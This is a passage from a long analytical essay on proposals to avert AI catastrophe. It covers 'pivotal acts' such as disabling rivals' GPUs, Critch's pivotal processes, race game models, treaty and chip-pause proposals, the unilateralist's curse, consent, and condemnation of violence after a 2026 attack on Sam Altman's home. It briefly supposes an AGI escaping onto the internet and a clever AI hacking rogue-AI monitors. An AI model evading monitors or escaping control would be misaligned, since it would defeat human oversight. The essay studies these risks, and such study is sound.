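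Such a company has to hire people who will take, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Critch predicted that these people would distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop cooperating with them. Distrust would also spread inside the company as it grew, because employees would know each other less well and a new colleague who expressed an ordinary outside opinion might look like someone about to betray the plan. If the company built a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence, and managers would find it hard to stop them from acting rashly.

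The sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch 2022), considers the problem from the chief executive's side. An employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day act against their own employer for the same reason, so the executive would have to worry about that employee stealing a copy of the AI.

Critch offered no cases to support these predictions. Secret weapons programmes have recruited thousands of capable people who worked together well enough, though with government authority and often in wartime. A private company would have neither advantage, so his fears seem reasonable for the actor he had in mind, but less so for a state.

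A company's intention to carry out a pivotal act can do harm even if the company never acts on it. Employees change jobs and talk, so competitors would probably hear of the plan. Critch thought they would fear being hurt if an attack on hardware went wrong, and fear losing all say over the future. Both fears would push them to hurry and take more risks. He therefore objected even to half-joking talk of such plans, which outsiders cannot easily tell from serious plans.

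*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* accepts that humanity should be able to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet. Critch objected only to AGI companies building that capacity. One reader suggested that a plan needs some mixture of technical and political ability, and that having less of one means needing more of the other. At the extremes, someone with a godlike AI needs nobody's agreement, while a ruler of the whole world needs no AI. Critch welcomed this and added that technical ability mostly helps people act alone, while political ability helps them respect others' consent.

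### When the plan makes rivals race

The forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* uses a simple game to support part of Critch's worry. Two equally capable companies each decide whether to race to build powerful AI. Racing carries a probability p of catastrophe, which both companies score as −1. If neither races, both score 0. The company that builds safe AI first scores u₁, and the other scores a smaller amount, u₂.

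If both race, the danger depends on whether the winner can stop the loser. If the first safe AI lets its owner take control of all other AI development, humanity runs the risk p only once. If it doesn't, the loser finishes its system too, and humanity has to survive both. With a p of 60%, a u₁ of 1 and a u₂ of 0.5, a company can expect these scores:

| The company's choice | Rival races | Rival holds back |
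|---|---|---|
| Race, if the winner can perform a pivotal act | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Race, if it cannot | −0.72 | −0.20 |
| Hold back | −0.40 | 0 |

If the rival is racing and a pivotal act is possible, joining the race (−0.30) is better than staying out (−0.40), because the danger is the same either way and joining gives the company an even chance of winning. If no pivotal act is possible, joining adds a second danger and is much worse than staying out.

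If the winner can perform such an act, a race between the two companies is always an *equilibrium* (neither gains by changing course alone), however little winning is worth. Without the act, a race is an equilibrium only if p is below (u₁ − u₂) / (2 + u₁ + u₂), which is about 14% with these numbers.

The post warns that a computer program did the algebra and that nobody checked the results carefully. The scores and conditions above are correct, but the post is wrong to say that, when a pivotal act is possible, mutual restraint can never withstand a small chance that the other company slips. Restraint is stable whenever p is above u₁ / (1 + u₁), or 50% here. At a p of 60%, a company should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. A credible plan for a pivotal act therefore doesn't make a race inevitable, but it does make it possible for suspicion alone to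 start one.

Pivotal acts have a benefit in the same model. If both companies race, humanity survives 40% of the time with the act and 16% of the time without it. Suppose that the companies either both race or both hold back, and that the chance of a race is 50% if nobody can perform an act. The chance of survival is then 58%, and it stays the same if the act becomes possible and the chance of a race rises to 70%. Any larger increase makes the act harmful on balance. Nobody knows how much such plans would affect the chance of a race.

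A pessimist will object that the model counts the world as safe if neither company races. If some third project will build lethal AI anyway, holding back has a payoff far below 0, and racing looks better in both versions. The model also assigns the same risk to a hurried race as to a careful project, which makes the pivotal act look better than it should.

### One actor or many

Critch's alternative to a pivotal act is a *pivotal process*, in which many people and institutions bring about the same change of course in many steps. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with a network of devices that could shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

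Critch argued that the second route is safer, because the world changes a piece at a time and people can respond if a piece goes wrong. He also thought it easier, because the participants would not keep alarming everyone else or have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He admitted that the coordination would be very difficult and did not predict that humanity would manage it.

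Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what they would do to a country that refused, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting authority would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another reader suggested that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated, and that a clever AI could probably hack it. A third pointed out that a false alarm might mean an attack on a machine in a foreign country.

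Yudkowsky's questions show that the outcome Critch described would need coercion, whoever brought it about, but they don't show that the route is irrelevant. Police forces also coerce people, but the public can correct them to some extent through courts and elections, and it has no similar way to correct a company acting in secret. However, Critch has not shown that a process could produce such a demanding outcome in time.

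Replies to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* show similar disagreements. One reader thought the term encouraged people to imagine heroic deeds. A team of heroes might have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, the reader said, but engineers make complex systems such as nuclear power stations safe mostly through many overlapping measures. A defender of the term answered that general lessons about complex systems are of little use for AGI, which has no close precedent, and that people who rely on them will die if AGI is the exception. The defender also thought that concrete plans force people to face unpleasant trade-offs that vague plans let them avoid.

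Both have a point, but the power station became safe only after decades of experience with many reactors, including failures. If AI allows only one critical try, people would have to put the overlapping measures in place before finding out whether they work.

### Whether governments can act in time

Supporters of pivotal acts mostly accept that an international effort would be better. Soares (2022) wrote in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* that a competent worldwide collaboration would be ideal, but that without one, the job would fall to whoever happened to be there at the critical moment.

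In the discussion of Soares's essay, a defender of his view expected AI to go from matching top scientists to far surpassing them in about a year, or perhaps five. The Go program AlphaGo and its successor went from beating a professional to being out of reach of every human player in less than a year. The defender said most hopes for governance seemed to need something like fifty years of warnings, mistakes and corrections.

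The other participant thought fifty years was too pessimistic and gave examples from arms control. Strategists worked out the main ideas of nuclear deterrence around 1960, and the superpowers signed an agreement based on them in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and countries signed it in 1972. New START, a later nuclear treaty, took about two years. On this comparison, the AI debate of 2022 resembled early 1962, when people had identified the danger but the Cuban Missile Crisis had not yet frightened their leaders.

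The examples show that governments can agree on a text quickly, but not that they will keep to it. The biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. An agreement on AI would need inspections from the start, because one hidden project could defeat it.

Someone who prefers a pivotal act to relying on governments has to be very pessimistic about governments. In the earlier example, humanity's chance of survival was 5% by default and 8% with a pivotal act. Suppose that a lasting worldwide halt would give researchers time to raise the chance of survival to 60%, and that a failed attempt at a halt would leave it at 5%. Working for the halt is then better than planning the act if the halt has more than about a 5.5% chance of happening. If the halt would raise survival only to 30%, it needs more than a 12% chance.

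Defenders of pivotal acts could reply that a company can support a treaty while keeping the act in reserve. Critch's objections apply here too, because governments are less likely to accept inspections from a company or country that they suspect of preparing to disable their computers.

### Protecting the future without deciding it

Soares's essay mainly answered another objection, that a small group should not have so much power over everyone's future. He agreed that it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes. He wrote that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place permanently, and that fixing today's morals in place would be one too. He proposed that the group first end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some fair process that allows for moral progress, without rushing it.

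He was fairly optimistic about the second task, because once nobody was about to destroy the world, people could take as long as they needed. He also thought that a group capable of solving alignment would probably have the sense to give up its power, and that the serious alignment researchers he knew all wanted to. He was much less optimistic about the first task, and thought that by far the most likely outcome was that alignment would fail and everyone would die.

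Protecting the future already involves deciding a good deal about it. A group that stops all other AI projects has to decide which research to forbid, how to monitor for it, what to do to people who disobey, and when the danger has passed. It also controls when the fair process begins. One reader who strongly agreed with Soares raised a different problem, that a future left free to develop in any direction could include torture.

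Researchers' good intentions don't guarantee much either, because researchers may not be in charge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that AGI aligned with its users creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. They think a technique could in principle reduce the risk of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse, but that preventing misuse depends especially on good governance. A pivotal act requires an AI aligned to carry out its operators' orders, so it carries the same risk of misuse. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that, as things stand, between one and ten people would control an aligned superintelligence, with few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. That is hard to reconcile with Soares's hope that whoever wins will hand over power.

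The question of whether anyone may take such power without consent belongs to premise 5 and to the next section.

### The turn to a treaty

MIRI no longer puts its hopes in a pivotal act. In 2017 it hoped that a careful team would build a limited, aligned AGI and use it to end the period of acute danger. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled that it had come to judge the research programme it began in 2017 to have "largely failed". Its 2024 communications strategy committed it to campaigning for a worldwide halt instead. The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times he would call his book a success only if it contributed to an effective international treaty. In October 2026 Soares put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings,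 Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), and called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI.

The reason MIRI gives on its website is that researchers are not on track to solve alignment before companies build smarter-than-human AI. Nobody can use such a system for a pivotal act without aligning it. The worked example had the same limit, and the people with some of the highest risk estimates seem to have accepted it.

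Scher and colleagues' proposal describes what MIRI wants instead. The United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in as many other countries as possible. At first, they would be the only two members of its executive council. The agreement might last for decades and would limit computing power and research, both of which Yudkowsky's 2022 exception mentioned.

The coalition would limit computing power by banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². People could keep using existing AI, but the ban would cover new models on the scale of some already in use, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times the banned threshold. To enforce the limits, countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of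 Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

The restrictions on research are the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them. But better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without permission. Progress can also come in larger jumps, as when the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold on its own. The coalition would therefore forbid work on more capable general AI. It would also use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the people with the skills to do such work, whom Scher and colleagues number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

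The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against violators and could then take stronger measures to disrupt a project (see "Preventive force by states"). Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would. They also admit that the political will does not exist yet, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

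This argument for a halt needs a much less extreme premise than the argument for a pivotal act. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, since governments impose strict controls on industries that pose far smaller risks. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a higher estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can. He recommends slowing down now and coordinating internationally, though he thinks shutting everything down is harder than it sounds.

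Scher and colleagues also reject the plan, popular with AI companies, of having early AGIs do the alignment research. They call it "an irresponsible gamble" because those systems may be neither aligned nor able to solve the problem in time.

Governments are still the obstacle. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation by November 2026. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, have interviewed arms-control negotiators and think a treaty is a non-starter, partly because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), they told Shapira they expected the two presidents to strike a deal directly after a deadly accident, such as a month-long power cut that killed two million people. Even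 then, Jeremie Harris said, nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

More than two dozen researchers proposed a way round part of this problem in October 2026. Under their "hardwired pause", manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that this is feasible because so few firms can supply the industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Anyone who tried to train a new frontier model in secret would need hundreds of thousands of older chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else. The researchers think the pause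 could last a decade or more. It is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, because several governments and companies would each have to do their part, and no one would need a superhuman AI to begin.

Scher and colleagues expect that covert projects or countries outside the agreement might threaten a halt despite the inspections. A leader who suspected such a project would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first, perhaps before alignment is solved.

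## Acting without others' agreement

A leader who broke a treaty to build superintelligence first would stake everyone's life on one government's judgement. A company that attacked its rivals' chips would do the same on its own judgement, with less authority. Premise 5, the claim that whoever takes the gamble is entitled to take it, is about reliability as well as morality, because when many parties can act alone, the one that does has often misjudged something.

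### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, remarking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done this and had not, but it took only one, and the rabbits' descendants stripped large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate how, when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everybody, the party that most overrates the step tends to take it.

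In their model, each of N parties wants only the common good, and acts if it estimates that the action's value is above zero. Each estimate is the true value V plus an independent random error. If V is negative, the chance that somebody acts anyway is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that one party's error is below x. Suppose the action is truly worth −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A party then favours the action only if its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five such parties the chance that at least one acts is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%.

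Nobody in this model is selfish or leans towards action. As with the optimiser's curse, the highest of many estimates is usually too high, and it gets higher as the group grows. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the goods.

### Why the gloomiest party acts

The curse affects estimates of baseline risk. Suppose everyone agrees that a gamble offers a 20% chance of survival, while the present course really offers 30%. Each party's estimate of the present course's chance is typically off by ten percentage points, and a party will gamble if its estimate falls below 20%. As before, with five parties there is a 58% chance that at least one will gamble.

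The baseline risk in this example is 70%, but on average the most pessimistic of five parties will estimate it at about 82%, and the most pessimistic of twenty at about 89%. If the parties also misjudge the gamble by about ten percentage points, the chance that at least one of five acts rises to about 75%. The party most likely to act is both too pessimistic about the present course and too optimistic about its own plan.

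A pessimist may answer that other people's inaction is poor evidence, because most of them have never studied the question and some earn their living by building AI. This is a fair point about the public and AI companies, but a much weaker one about other pessimists. Critch and the leaders of MIRI have studied the danger for years and accept that it is severe, but have still declined to support most drastic schemes.

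The parties' errors may not be independent either. If all five had read the same arguments and made exactly the same mistake, the chance of action would fall back to 16%. But the group would be no better at catching the mistake than any one member, so agreement among people who have read the same arguments is weaker evidence than it looks.

Pessimists can also use the same model to object to the present course. A company can release a dangerous system on its own judgement, and the company with the lowest estimate of the risk is likely to go first. But a gamble to stop that company adds the errors of the most pessimistic party to those of the most optimistic one.

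### Deferring to other people

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The most obvious method is for the parties to share their evidence and talk until their estimates converge. But they may not know who the others are, the evidence may be dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree after talking.

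A party that cannot consult the others can lower its estimate of an action's value by asking what the action would probably be worth if everyone else had considered it and declined. In one of the paper's examples, a party that is the only one able to act should do so if its estimate is above 0. That threshold rises to 0.54 if two parties could act and to 1 if four could.

Alternatively, a party can keep its own opinion and let the group decide, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The parties might vote or follow the law. If they can't vote, each can act only when it honestly expects that a majority would agree, which in practice means having evidence that would persuade others.

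The table applies these rules to five parties, with the same errors as before. One column is for an action whose true value is −1, and the other is for an action whose true value is +1.

| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Beneficial action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each party follows its own estimate | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One party, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
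| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Any party can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

A vote prevents nearly all the harm and blocks a beneficial action only 3% of the time. A rule that gives everyone a veto blocks a beneficial action more often than not. This is the same curse in reverse, because the party that most underrates the action decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify as examples. A worldwide halt to AI development has this weakness too, since one country that underrates the danger can undermine it.

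Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have developed the ability but did not because they thought the idea was bad. A vote among the companies capable of building superintelligence would therefore exclude everyone who had refused to work on it because of the danger. It would also exclude the billions of people whose lives would depend on the result.

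Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments in combining DNA until they could discuss the hazards. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. However, few of the microbiologists stood to lose much money by waiting, which is not true of AI companies.

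### When deference blocks a needed step

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have led to bad results in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of the officials who could have done the same presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that tribal loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would only hold them back more.

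Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the rest. They also say the unilateralist's curse can be real even if it has done good on balance, which it may have done by offsetting excessive respect for authority in earlier centuries.

The examples also differ from a gamble with everyone's survival, because none of these people staked strangers' lives on a plan that would probably fail. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, and acted alone by refusing to help start a catastrophe. Schindler and Tubman rescued people who wanted to be rescued. Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands, a rule the hospital could have dropped if it had failed.

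The essay accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need more caution, but says that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor there. Bostrom and colleagues give a counterexample. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

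One reader made a better point in the essay's favour. Groups judge well when their members think independently, and pressure to conform can destroy that independence. The reader advised people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher at Oxford, argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that most of society can live with the curse. He gave the example of a chemist who overrates a new malaria drug but does little harm, because years of testing follow. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare but enormous disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he said future AI fit all three descriptions.

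### Many gambles at once

Armstrong also observed that society benefits from entrepreneurs who pursue projects most people think worthless. If three start-ups each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 27% chance that at least one succeeds, and investors bear most of the cost of the failures. When groups gamble with everyone's survival, every one of them must succeed, as in the earlier example of three developers with roulette odds. At the same 10% odds, the chance that all three groups succeed is 0.1%.

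Someone who puts the chance of survival on the present course at 5% would gain by taking a gamble that offers 10%, but only if nobody else gambles. Suppose two groups face this choice, and each must decide without knowing what the other will do. Survival has a 5% chance if neither gambles, 10% if one does and 1% if both do. Let x be the probability, from 0 to 1, that the other group gambles. The chance of survival is then (10 − 9x)% if a group gambles and (5 + 5x)% if it holds back, so gambling is better only if x is below about 36%.

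But the other group has much the same evidence, so an argument for gambling that convinces one group will probably convince the other, and then both should hold back. The best result, 10%, requires exactly one group to gamble, and they can reliably arrange that only by agreeing on which one. In this example, acting without agreement lowers the chance of survival, so a failure of premise 5 also undermines premise 3.

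The 0.1% figure assumes that the gambles are independent. If all three groups used the same method and it worked either for everyone or for no one, the chance would stay at 10%. Trying several approaches at once, though usually wise, is unwise when each could kill everybody. The figure also assumes that no group succeeds early enough to stop the others, although advocates of pivotal acts hope that one will.

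### Whose lives are at stake

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has criticised Bostrom for leaving consent out of his analysis of when to launch superintelligence. Häggström (2025) discusses consent at more length in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, where he imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would say no.

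Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new AI model. He admits that a good model offers far more than saving five minutes. But he points out that a disaster could kill eight billion people, that nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability, and that the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström is criticizing the AI companies, but the last point also applies to a group that planned to attack them for humanity's sake, since it would not have asked humanity either.

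It is not obvious how to ask people whether they agree to a risk. Medical patients can give or refuse informed consent, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that this idea does not carry over to projects that affect many people. If each person has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead, and if they don't, some people bear the risk without agreeing to it. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says that nothing of the kind exists.

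Häggström's historical precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found this very unlikely but added that the argument's complexity made further work "highly desirable". Häggström says that the project went ahead with its test in July 1945 despite that remaining doubt. The report he quotes dates from 1946, so it cannot show exactly what the people in charge knew a year earlier, but they did make the decision in secret on behalf of everyone on Earth.

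The calculation was right, and the atmosphere could not have ignited. But the case does little to justify a gamble on AI. The physicists had equations to back their belief that the chance of destroying the world was tiny, whereas even supporters of the gambles in this debate expect them to fail most of the time.

### The emergency reply

A defender of the gamble can say that doing nothing also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used a mild version of this reply to defend AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might protect against them. Häggström objects that a limit of this kind means little if it applies to each new model separately. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity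 would be slightly more likely to be extinct than alive. (The total would be lower if surviving one release were evidence that similar systems are safe.)

The reply is much stronger for someone who thinks the baseline risk is high. If a gamble really raises everyone's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, each person has a reason to agree to it, and the defender can claim that people would consent if they knew the facts.

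But people disagree about the chance of catastrophe from AI. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey put it at 10%, and by that estimate the same gamble would lower the chance of survival from 90% to 20%. Someone who imposes the gamble is relying on an estimate that most informed people reject, and exposing everybody to a risk that those people would consider insane.

Medicine allows an exception to consent in emergencies. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger who would otherwise die, because the patient can't answer, there is no time to wait, and the patient would almost certainly agree. But a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however sure the surgeon is that the patient is wrong. The emergency exception doesn't fit a gamble meant to reduce AI risk, because the people affected can be asked, and they disagree about how high the risk is.

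The defender could respond that a patient who refuses surgery risks only himself, while people who build dangerous AI risk everyone. That difference is real, and it means the companies can't claim the public's consent either. But it doesn't give whoever wants to stop them the authority to act for the public. If nobody has agreed to the present course or to the gamble, the obvious next step is to seek the public's agreement through elections, legislation or a treaty.

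In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. His original fear was reasonable, but by the time he changed his mind he could no longer take back what he had told people.

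### Private violence

Almost everyone prominent in the debate, including those with the highest risk estimates, rejects the idea that a high baseline risk justifies violence by individuals. But such violence might seem justified if the risk justified drastic action by anyone who believed in it.

The question became pressing in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he was threatening to burn down the building, according to Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The charges included attempted murder and arson, as Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported. According to an FBI complaint described in Duffy's *The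 attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (2026), the man was carrying a document about the danger AI poses to humanity, with the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives and investors. His lawyer said that he was in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged what was at most a property crime. No court had tried the charges by July, when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had just set a date for the preliminary hearing.

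In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its headquarters after a person once associated with the protest group Stop AI expressed interest in hurting the company's employees. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". The note suggests a dispute over local construction, not fear of extinction. Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence.

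Safety groups condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in about two years, that moderators had once warned him over an ambiguous one, and that he had no role in the organisation. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would. Stop AI had removed its co-founders after they made what it called provocative statements about violence.

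The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the leading voices among those who fear extinction had for years condemned all violence except what the state needs to enforce the law. Yudkowsky explained his reasons at length that month in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). His objection in principle rests on the difference between law and other kinds of force. When lawful force works as it should, it comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn, so anyone can avoid it by obeying them. Private violence makes everyone afraid of attackers whose rules they cannot know. Yudkowsky wants a law against building superintelligence, and he wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the enforcement of the law.

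He also argued that violence could not work. A ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, because a system built in Iceland would also kill people in California. If one executive disappeared, the company would appoint another, and if one company closed, its researchers would join its competitors. In his view, closing 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death.

Yudkowsky compared attacking AI executives to a parent killing puppies in the belief that this will cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis. One reader thought the comparison unfair because AI executives, unlike puppies, have some influence on the danger, and suggested a parent who attacks cigarette smokers instead. That better matches how an attacker might think, but the attack still wouldn't cure the child.

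Violence may also lower humanity's chance of survival. In the first example of a baseline, a 20% chance of a strong government response put the overall chance of survival at 14%. If attacks lowered the chance of a strong response to 15%, the overall chance of survival would fall to 11.75%. To make up the loss, the attacks would have to raise the chance of survival without one from 5% to about 7.6%, and nothing suggests that they could.

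Some evidence points to a backlash. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Yudkowsky added that some people who want faster AI development had been taunting its opponents for not being violent, which they would hardly do if they expected violence to hurt their own side.

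The effect on public opinion is less certain than this suggests. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that a radical fringe can make a movement's moderates look more credible, and that the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised the fringe. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research on protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Others doubted the research, since movements that won by force tend to hide or excuse it afterwards. The case against attacking people holds either way, because killing someone for doing a job that a successor would take over is wrong even if it wins the killer's cause some attention.

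The unilateralist's curse is at its worst with violence, because almost anyone is physically able to commit it. If ten thousand people were desperate enough to consider it, and each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of going through with it, the chance that at least one would is 63%. Movements therefore have good reason to reject violence without exceptions, since any exception leaves each desperate person to judge whether it applies. PauseAI argues that peaceful organisations also reduce the danger directly, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* similarly argues that people are less likely to turn to violence if they believe they can control AI companies through votes and laws. OpenAI, however, has lobbied against such laws.

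One of Yudkowsky's readers accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that this always favours the state. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought a king who was breaking established rules, and some modern governments use force as unpredictably as any private attacker. Another reader answered that political violence is useful only where people have no other means of changing things, such as elections. People in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, do have such means. The distinction between predictable punishment and vigilantism is less clear between countries, because a state that never signed a treaty has not agreed to its rules, and no court has reliable power over both sides.

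## Preventive force by states

International law rarely allows a state to attack another country over a future danger. A *pre-emptive* attack responds to evidence that the enemy is about to strike, while a *preventive* war begins earlier, because the attacker believes that war is coming anyway and that delay will make it worse. In the 1840s the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster accepted a first strike only against a danger that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means or moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use his test, which would not permit an attack on a half-built data centre.

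The Soviet Union of 1945 would not have met that standard either. Yet for several years some very able people wanted the United States to threaten or attack it before it had many nuclear weapons. Their case is the closest historical use of the argument that a high baseline risk justifies a high-variance gamble.

### Russell's ultimatum

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet government refused. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been jailed for opposing the First World War, wanted the Western powers to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted such controls. His statements bear on each of the five premises.

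Russell thought that war would probably come. In a private letter of September 1945, quoted by Blitz in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, he expected a war that would begin with the destruction of London and leave a world without civilised people. In October 1947, according to the newspaper report *Europe's Fate in New War*, he told an audience in Amsterdam that once Russia had a store of bombs it would make demands that America would resent, and that the resulting war would finish western Europe except as a site for military outposts. In the early 1950s he put the odds of war at six to four. Those odds are much lower than the 90% or 95% that some AI pessimists give for catastrophe, and the arsenals of the day could not have killed everyone.

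On premise 2, Bertrand Russell claimed that an early war would be much less bad than a late one, not that the West had nothing to lose. At Westminster School in November 1948, he compared a fairly quick Western victory before Russia had the bomb with a victory after "frightful carnage" once it did. Six months earlier, in a letter to an American, Walter Marseille, he had expected war to leave western Europe without civilisation for centuries, and had still thought it worthwhile.

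Premise 3 depended on the threat working. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traces how Russell's confidence that it would work fell. In 1947 he thought it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. In March 1948 he offered no opinion, and in the letter to Marseille that May he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. In public he then moved towards recommending a strong defence, but in private he still favoured the gamble after he had stopped believing the threat would work.

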